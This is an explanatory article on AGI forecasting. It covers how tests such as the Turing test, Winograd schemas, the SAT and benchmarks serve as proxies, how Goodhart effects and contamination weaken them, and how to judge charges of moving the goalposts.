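# Proxy drift and the charge of moving the goalposts in AGI forecasting

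## How AGI forecasting questions use tests as proxies

AGI forecasting means estimating when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ widely. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Forecasts about such a loose term are hard to mark right or wrong, so forecasters write questions about things they can check, such as an exam score or the result of a Turing test. In a Turing test, a judge trades text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell them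 apart.

When a system passes a test, people argue over what the pass means. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Four academics at the same university, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, later argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They base this on more than the Turing test. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they describe three tiers of evidence, with adequate conversation at the bottom, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in the middle, and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make either, at the top. They say the best models have cleared the lower two.

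Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses scores on well-known tasks with flexible competence in new situations. They point out that chatbots have "passed" Turing tests before by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges. They also accuse the other side of redefining AGI downwards until existing systems fit. The more familiar accusation is the opposite, that people make the standard stricter whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American gives the example of chess, which served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less.

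Some of the evidence in the sceptics' reply has dated quickly. The sceptics gave little weight to AI mathematics because the proofs they knew of covered isolated problems. By September 2026, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI was reporting that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. But there is no agreement on whether even a high test score is good evidence of general intelligence. When Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman both suggested that month that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test. AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

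### From target to resolution criteria

A forecaster's *target* is what they want to know, here whether general intelligence exists yet. A *proxy* is a checkable event or score that stands in for the target. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950. According to The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026), he thought "Can machines think?" was too open to interpretation to be much use, so he offered his imitation game instead. Forecasters call this *operationalization*, which means turning a vague claim into a question with a checkable answer. The written rules that decide the answer are the *resolution criteria*.

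Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters read the criteria and enter probabilities; for a "when" question, they spread their probability over a range of dates. Metaculus combines these entries into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, its administrators *resolve* the question, or declare the official answer, and the forecasters receive scores.

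These questions only work if their criteria leave little to argue about. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check credited to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to settle this way, because even someone who could see the future wouldn't know how to tell such a goal from any other. "When will AGI arrive?" has the same problem. The guidelines suggest breaking such a theme into several specific propositions. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", these might cover its GDP ranking, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the size of the public debt.

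The drawback is that none of those propositions is the same as American decline. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, while the ones that resolve soon are of debatable relevance. They think a cluster of proxies can reduce the problem if each correlates strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with the others, since an indicator that always moves with another adds no information.

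Gil argues in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that a proxy is fine if it carries substantial information about what the asker cares about. For example, it is probably fine to settle a market on a presidential election by credible media reports, even though the reports occasionally differ from the result. Gil calls a question *misaligned* to the extent that its letter diverges from its spirit, and notes that an unambiguous question can still be badly misaligned. Precise wording helps people agree on the answer but does not make the answer informative.

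### The "weakly general AI" question

On 18 January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, one attempt to operationalize AGI. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had entered forecasts.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question in full. The background text names the target, a machine capable of the same general-purpose reasoning and problem solving as humans, and explains why a sharper question would help. In one survey half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds would not reach even until 2100 or later. The criteria then require a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

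- Pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award offered by a chatbot contest. The machine has to convince judges that it is the human and, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* puts it, that the human is the AI.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset, where people also score above 90%. These are multiple-choice puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to, and solving them takes knowledge of the world.
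- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from roughly 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system must work from images of the exam pages.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. This is a test of learning an unfamiliar environment by trying things out.

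Several of these conditions seem designed to prevent a system from passing a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but permits other mathematics problems. The cap on playing time rules out a system that masters the game only after an enormous number of attempts. The "unified" clause requires the system to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays. According to the text, this clause is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs under one name, not to demand introspection as a fifth ability.

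Requiring a single unified system does not ensure that the system is general. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would…*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes fine-tuning one existing language model (training it further) on SAT questions, Winogrande puzzles and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle everything and could talk about what it was doing, but it might be worse than before at tasks unlike those three.

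The question can resolve through either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system could meet the criteria, so nobody has to run the tests. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. Metaculus now advises against this arrangement and reserves resolution for its own administrators. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later.

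Readers have disagreed about which criterion is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test because it is the only adversarial one, with judges actively trying to catch the machine out. On a play-money market titled *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified clause. The researcher Andy Matuschak was confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could meet every criterion except the game. If he was right, conversation, Winograd puzzles and school mathematics were less independent as evidence than they had looked in 2020, because one kind of system could pick up all three together. Karger and colleagues advise question writers to avoid this redundancy.

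People have also disagreed about how strict the criteria should be overall. Matuschak said GPT-4 was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", and by that standard the Metaculus criteria are stricter than the term "AGI" itself. But *A Definition of AGI* gives the same model a score of 27% on its scale.

### Complaints about tests and complaints about people

*Proxy drift* is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its target, so that passing the proxy is weaker evidence about the target than people expected. The phrase is not a standard term. A similar term is "evaluation drift", which Arize's *What Is Evaluation Drift?* uses for software teams whose tests no longer measure the behaviour they care about.

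The idea is easiest to see in terms of odds. A forecaster starts with some odds that a given system is general. If the system passes a test, the forecaster should multiply those odds by

P(pass | general) ÷ P(pass | not general).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster expects a general system to pass a test 95% of the time and a non-general one 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 19. If half of all non-general systems actually pass, the multiplier falls to 1.9 and a pass is only weak evidence. The pass rate for non-general systems can be higher than expected because the forecaster misjudged the test at the start, or because developers later found ways to pass it that need no general ability.

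*Moving the goalposts* means replacing a standard with a harder one after someone has met it, without good reason or without admitting the change. The charge concerns a person's conduct, so the odds above can't establish it. The accuser needs to know what the person said would count and what they said afterwards. A change of mind doesn't prove the charge by itself. *Summits and Goalposts* calls the legitimate cases "false summits", where an ability that once seemed sufficient for intelligence stops looking sufficient when a machine has it.

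A test can drift as a proxy while a sceptic also moves the goalposts. For example, a sceptic might write in 2020 that a 90% Winograd score would convince them. A model then reaches 90%, largely because its training data contained very similar sentences. The sceptic responds that the test was always worthless and asks for a robot that can cook dinner. The test did drift, but the sceptic also moved the goalposts, because they had accepted the test in writing and now pretend they hadn't. If they had admitted overrating the test and explained why the model's score was misleading, only the complaint about the test would stand. A second sceptic who had already dismissed Winograd puzzles in 2020 would not have moved the goalposts either.

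In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that developers train systems towards benchmarks. They also argue that their opponents have weakened the meaning of AGI. The first complaint is about the tests and the second is about the opponents, so proving one would not prove the other. Developers could have gamed every benchmark in use even if Chen and his co-authors never changed their definition.

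### What a pass might settle

When an AI system passes the test, people tend to conflate whether the forecasting question resolves, whether anyone has achieved AGI, and whether someone's earlier prediction was wrong.

Questions resolve according to their written criteria, so a question can resolve negatively even though the event it was meant to track happened, or positively even though it didn't. Gil describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved negatively because it required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm the details. *Best practices for question writing* warns of the reverse case, the "spurious resolution", in which a question about deadly incidents in the contested South China Sea could resolve positively because a battleship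 accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The same guide notes that some questions depend on whether anyone bothers to try. An AI lab could build a very general system and never test it on Montezuma's Revenge, although the clause about developers' statements makes this less of an obstacle.

A forecasting question can resolve correctly under its criteria and still miss its target, so deciding whether anyone has reached the target takes a further judgement. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on that judgement for a more demanding sister question on Metaculus. Once that question resolves, the market resolves "no" if its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders at one point put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76%, but so few took part that the figure means little.

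Whether a test result refutes an earlier prediction depends on what the person predicted. Someone who said that no machine would reach 90% on Winogrande before 2030 is wrong if one does, whether or not the score is evidence of intelligence. The same result doesn't refute a prediction that there would be no AGI before 2030, unless the person who made it had agreed to treat the test as decisive. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened wasn't plainly wrong either, though their forecasting score will be worse for it.

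In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for the weakly general AI question showed an estimate of 17 October 2027. Under the resolution criteria, that is the estimated date when a unified system will pass four tests. Metaculus moderators check that a headline claims neither more nor less than its criteria, but readers may still think of the target the tests stand in for, and some forecasters may have done the same. According to Gil, if the criteria have drifted from that target, forecasters who follow them don't tell people what they wanted to know about AGI, while those who predict the target give a useful answer but lose points when the question resolves on its wording.

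## How a test score separates from the ability it stood for

The usual explanation for proxy drift is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The law comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls estimating for the Bank of England, around 1970, how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years it broke down for the broad measure of money that the Bank was watching, though it held for a narrower one. Banks that were now free to compete had raised their deposit rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which swelled the broad measure.

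Goodhart observed that, across developed countries, the formula that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. He wrote this in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about auditing in British universities.

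Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. They call the target the goal and the proxy the metric. With an AI test, the goal is some ability and the metric is the test score. A developer, a customer or a forecaster might rely on that score.

### Four ways a score can mislead

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without cheating. An imperfect score reflects both ability and error, so picking the highest scorers also selects for luck. If a lab tests fifty versions of a model and keeps the best scorer, that version is probably good, but its score was probably also helped by luck, so it will tend to do worse on the next test.

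The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that score = ability + error, where ability and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Then

expected ability given score s = s × (ability variance) ÷ (ability variance + error variance).

If the variances of ability and error are equal, a score of 2 implies an expected ability of 1. If some developers then start training for the test much more than others, and this triples the error variance, the same score implies an expected ability of only 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the variances for the tests in the Metaculus question.

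*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because a forecaster who knows the variances can correct for it. But the correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, in the same model, the law is weak when errors are normally distributed, so a higher score still means higher expected ability. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high ability, the highest scorers tend to be less able than those just below them. This might happen on an AI leaderboard if a few weak models had trained on the test answers.

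*Extremal* Goodhart happens when scores move outside the range where anyone has checked what they mean. Suppose that among early chatbots, those scoring 60% on a reasoning test held better conversations than those scoring 50%. That pattern is weak evidence about a chatbot scoring 95%, because none existed then, and the first one might work very differently. A statistical correction won't help much, since the old data contain no sign of the change.

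In *causal* Goodhart, the person relying on the metric changes something that breaks its connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which can weaken the correlation between two tests, and a teacher who changes the grades without improving learning. A lab does the equivalent of teaching test-taking skills when it tracks its models' reasoning with a multiple-choice test and then trains them on thousands of multiple-choice questions. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is closer to changing the grades. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on web text, which includes tests people have posted.

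*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals. A developer who knows that customers compare models on one benchmark might test many versions and publish only the best result. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A forecasting question by itself probably puts little pressure on a test, but forecasters tend to choose well-known benchmarks that developers already compete on.

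### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The history of the Winograd puzzles in the weakly general AI question is unusually well documented, partly because two of the people who built the original test later helped write an account of its defeat. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. His standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase.

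*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that the pairing was supposed to block shortcuts. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which a racing car or a school bus is "going so fast". The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense, such as the knowledge that a thing doesn't fit into a container smaller than itself. Levesque and his collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, assumed that a machine would need this knowledge just as a person does.

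Several colleagues doubted the challenge from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

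For some years the test looked hard for machines. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from existing writing. In May 2019 Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, and a month later another team reached 89.0% on a reformatted version of the challenge. Both teams used language models trained on huge amounts of text.

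Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, asked whether such models had acquired common sense or had found patterns that the puzzle writers left in by mistake. About 13.5% of the original sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees.

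Paid crowd workers wrote about 77,000 questions for WinoGrande, a harder test set, and other workers checked each one, which left 53,000. Those questions still contained subtler patterns that could give away the answer. In one pair, a monkey loves some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer correctly by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey likes, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

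Their filter, AFLITE, looked for such patterns automatically. The team used 6,000 questions to adapt a language model called RoBERTa, then used it to convert each of the remaining questions into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If the classifiers got a question right at least 75% of the time, the team took this as a sign that a shallow pattern gave the answer away. They removed up to 500 such questions per round, retraining the classifiers each time, until few were left to remove. People scored 94.0% on the 12,282 questions that remained, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many training examples they had.

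The gap suggests that the earlier scores overstated machine common sense. But the filter used RoBERTa to find easy questions, and RoBERTa was also among the best models tested, so part of its low score may come from how the team chose the questions. Training on WinoGrande also raised the best score on the original 273 sentences to 90.1%, which Sakaguchi and colleagues warned might be another sign of shared flaws in the datasets.

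Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to as well. The challenge's few hundred sentences also covered very little of what people know. They had considered asking systems to explain their answers, but left this out because nobody knew how to mark an explanation. They doubt that any test made of many small instances of one simple task would do much better.

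That verdict on the test holds up well, though the evidence about the models is from 2022 and is a poor guide to what systems can do now. Hofstadter's prediction also needs qualifying, because the systems that won were built on general-purpose language models, with extra training on pronoun puzzles, and later versions of the same technology could do far more. The score was weak evidence that the 2019 systems had common sense, even though the method behind it turned out to be important.

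By 2022 specially trained models were close to human level on all the Winograd collections. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

Even a score close to the human one may not show how reliable a model is. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. For anyone relying on the model, that rate can matter more than its score on a single try.

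### Exams written for people

Forecasters like exams because the questions already exist and there are human scores to compare with, but the comparison can be misleading. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile appeared to be based on a comparison with people who took the exam in February. Many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July, so they are a weaker group than usual.

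Martínez kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed the comparison group. Against a July sitting, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. He estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He also questioned how the essays had been graded, which makes the score less certain. But if the score is roughly right, GPT-4 passed comfortably, so Martínez's correction matters much more for claims about how the model compares with lawyers than for whether it could pass. The SAT criterion in the Metaculus question is also a percentile, so it depends on the choice of comparison group.

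Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had a cleaner test because he wrote and graded the exam himself. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his economics midterms, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A. One exam did not settle the bet, but Caplan wrote that he now expected to lose.

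*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and it depends on who takes the test. A law exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is still informative about people because someone who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can almost always also read a client's email, remember last week's meeting and notice that a document is missing. Those abilities need not occur together in a model, which may also have read more past exam papers than any student could.

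*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This hardly matters for students, but language models had trouble with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not have predicted how they did on the same problems with harder arithmetic. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, because a student who understands one phrasing will usually understand the others. Models are more sensitive to phrasing.

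### How common the problem is

Bean and colleagues also checked how often benchmark makers address validity. They screened 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords, a language model and a manual check, which left 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each.

Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Some of the review's judgements are uncertain, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Still, the review shows that a forecaster who picks a published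 benchmark usually can't assume it is valid.

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when their scores are so close together, often near the maximum, that it can no longer separate them. This is called *saturation*. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured it for 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference to expect from noise. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). An index of 1 means there is no gap. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, where the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

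By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly (0.9 or more). But to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues made the unusual choice to calculate the noise using the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. This makes the noise look bigger and the models look more alike. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate and probably a high one.

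Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Private test questions gave no visible protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions secret.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that when a valid benchmark is saturated near its maximum score, the top models may simply have mastered the task. The index can't distinguish mastery from test-specific training, and it can also be high when all the models are stuck at a low score. Benchmarks can also understate ability. OpenAI found that some of the checks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rejected working solutions. It also found that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

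### Telling ability from preparation

A developer whose model tops a benchmark can reply that the model is good at the task, and often this is true. Training a model on mathematics problems makes it better at mathematics as well as at mathematics tests. In the earlier formula, if training triples the variance of both ability and error, a score of 2 still implies an expected ability of 1. Someone who cites Goodhart's law against a particular score therefore needs evidence about that score.

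The simplest check for memorised answers is to ask questions written after the model's training ended. Caplan had discussed his midterm on his blog, and some readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers, so he gave it a new midterm, on which it got another A. That makes memorised answers a poor explanation, but a new exam by the same professor will resemble his old ones, so the result can't rule out practice on that style of question.

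Rewording the questions tests whether a model depends on their exact wording. *WinoWhat* paraphrases the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, and all the models tested did worse on the paraphrases. Memorisation seemed to explain little of the drop, which suggests the models were relying on features of the phrasing even in sentences they had not seen. The comparison is fair only if people find the paraphrases as easy as the originals, so human scores on both versions matter too.

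Performance on related tasks is the best evidence of general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two patterns to look for. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. They should also be less closely tied to scores on tests of other things, which is *discriminant validity*. Without the second pattern, the mathematics scores might reflect only that some models are bigger or better at following instructions. Developers can still make this check unreliable by training for all the popular benchmarks, so it works best with tasks they had no reason to prepare for.

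Kocijan and colleagues suggest some other tasks that might draw on the knowledge tested by the trophy and suitcase question. Someone who knows that large things don't fit into small containers can use this to follow a story, plan how to load a container or write a program for a robot that loads one. A system trained only to choose between two nouns can't do any of these things, however high its Winograd score. If a model can do all of them on problems it hasn't seen before, its score is much harder to dismiss as a trick.

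## How to judge a charge of moved goalposts

Even if a test was always weak, the people who now dismiss it may have trusted it until a machine passed. Those who suspect this often cite the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

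McCorduck's paradox is partly about labels. Software that reads printed text is now ordinary office equipment, and AI researchers sometimes avoided the term "AI" themselves when it was out of favour. Brooks's remark is about explanation. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1948, in a passage quoted in *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026). He wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because the second had "found out the rules of its behaviour". The second man may be prejudiced, or he may have learned something important, and the term "AI effect" applies to his change of mind in either case.

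### Experiments on the AI effect

The psychologists Santoro and Monin looked for a related effect in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. They first listed ten attributes they thought people share with AI, such as logic, language and memory, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as humour, morality and having relationships. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that a survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

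In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article and then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Half read about the "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, a brief mention of AI advances was enough to produce the effect. Another study examined whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

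Santoro and Monin had also expected the shared attributes to lose importance, but this did not happen. Tesler's line is about abilities that people stop counting, whereas the participants kept counting logic and language and only gave more weight to other things. They were also rating what makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent.

The results suggest that news about AI can shift people's standards without any argument about a particular test. They can't show that a particular critic is wrong. The experiment compared group averages, so it doesn't identify which participants changed their minds, and a critic with a poor motive can still have a good argument. People can also have motives to prefer an easy standard, for example if they sell AI systems.

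### Three checks

To judge a charge against a particular critic, it helps to ask three things:

- Was the stricter standard on record before the pass?
- Can the critic explain how the system passed without the ability?
- Does the critic now name a result that would count?

A charge of moved goalposts has to rest on the critic's own record. It's easy to pair one sceptic's old promise with another's new demand and find a contradiction that neither made. If someone else raised the same objection before the test was passed, the objection isn't new, but that doesn't excuse a critic who endorsed the test at the time.

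A critic's explanation of how a system passed a test needs to be specific enough to check. "It's only pattern matching" is not much use, because a critic could say it about any result. "The judges never asked about anything difficult" is better, because someone can read the transcripts to see whether it's true.

A critic who can't name any result that would count may have a standard that no machine could meet. They might reasonably distrust any single test, but they should then be able to describe a combination of results that would change their mind.

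These checks can give different answers. A critic with no earlier record may still have found a real flaw in the test.

### How much a critic can discount a pass

Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 10% chance of being AGI. The forecaster also expects AGI to pass a certain test 95% of the time and lesser systems to pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be AGI, and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 lesser systems, 45 would pass. So 95 of the 140 passes would come from AGI, and a pass raises the probability that the system is AGI to 68%.

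Now suppose lesser systems turn out to pass 60% of the time. Then 540 of them pass, AGI accounts for 95 of 635 passes, and the probability rises only to 15%. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the probability can depend on the estimated pass rate of lesser systems, which forecasters rarely write down.

The revision from 68% to 15% is legitimate if evidence supports the 60%, such as other systems that pass the test and then fail at simple related tasks. But whoever asserted the 5% made a wrong prediction about lesser systems and should say so. If their only reason for the 60% is that they dislike the conclusion, they are moving the goalposts.

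A pass can also be evidence about the test itself. Suppose the forecaster had assumed from the start an 80% chance that lesser systems pass 5% of the time and a 20% chance that the test is easy and they pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of AGI to 40%. It also raises the probability that the test was easy from 20% to 53%, because lesser systems pass easy tests more often. This defends a forecaster who trusts a test less after a pass, without any other evidence, but only if they had doubts about the test beforehand.

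### The Turing test before 2025

The Turing test is a good case for these checks because people have argued about it in print for 75 years. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast about progress, and he didn't say that fooling 30% of judges would prove a machine could think, but many people later treated that figure as the pass mark.

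In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the unrestricted Turing test, where judges can ask about anything, is more than hard enough, because a machine could hardly pass it without being able to do many other intelligent things. He warned against drawing the same conclusion from restricted versions. The demand for wide-ranging and searching questions is therefore at least forty years old.

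The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wrote a demanding test into a bet. Kurzweil says a computer will pass by the end of 2029 and Kapor says it won't, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

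- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses the judges and fills in the details. The rules don't require the judges to be experts, and they let every candidate, human or machine, invent a life story. The rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent, which leaves some room for argument.

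In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and about a third of its judges believed it was human after five-minute conversations. People began congratulating Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he rejected the result. He thought five minutes made it easy to fool naive judges, and that the persona of a child with limited English effectively restricted the conversation. When he asked the program how many marbles he would have if he added two to two, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number.

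Accepting Goostman's pass would have helped Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster, so his objection is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. He had also agreed to two-hour interviews twelve years earlier, and had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would announce a pass too soon. His complaint about Goostman's persona is weaker, since his own rules allow fictional histories, but a long interview would probably have exposed Goostman despite the persona.

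### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the result that revived the argument, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. They first posted it in March 2025 and published it in a journal in May 2026, with a longer follow-up experiment. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they explain that earlier studies had often used an easier version, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Their experiments used the standard version, with a human and a machine side by side.

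The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as judges and as human witnesses. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the 1,023 games analysed had a median of only eight messages each. Some models received a basic prompt that gave them some background and told them to convince the judge they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

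| System | Prompt | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges were not significantly better than chance at picking the human. A small or careless experiment could also produce that result, which is why the check with ELIZA matters. GPT-4.5 with the persona exceeded this standard, because both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person. LLaMa's pass is weaker, because it won 45% of 108 games among the undergraduates, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

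The verdict depends a good deal on the standard. With only the basic prompt, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell well short of 50% but beat the 30% implied by Turing's forecast.

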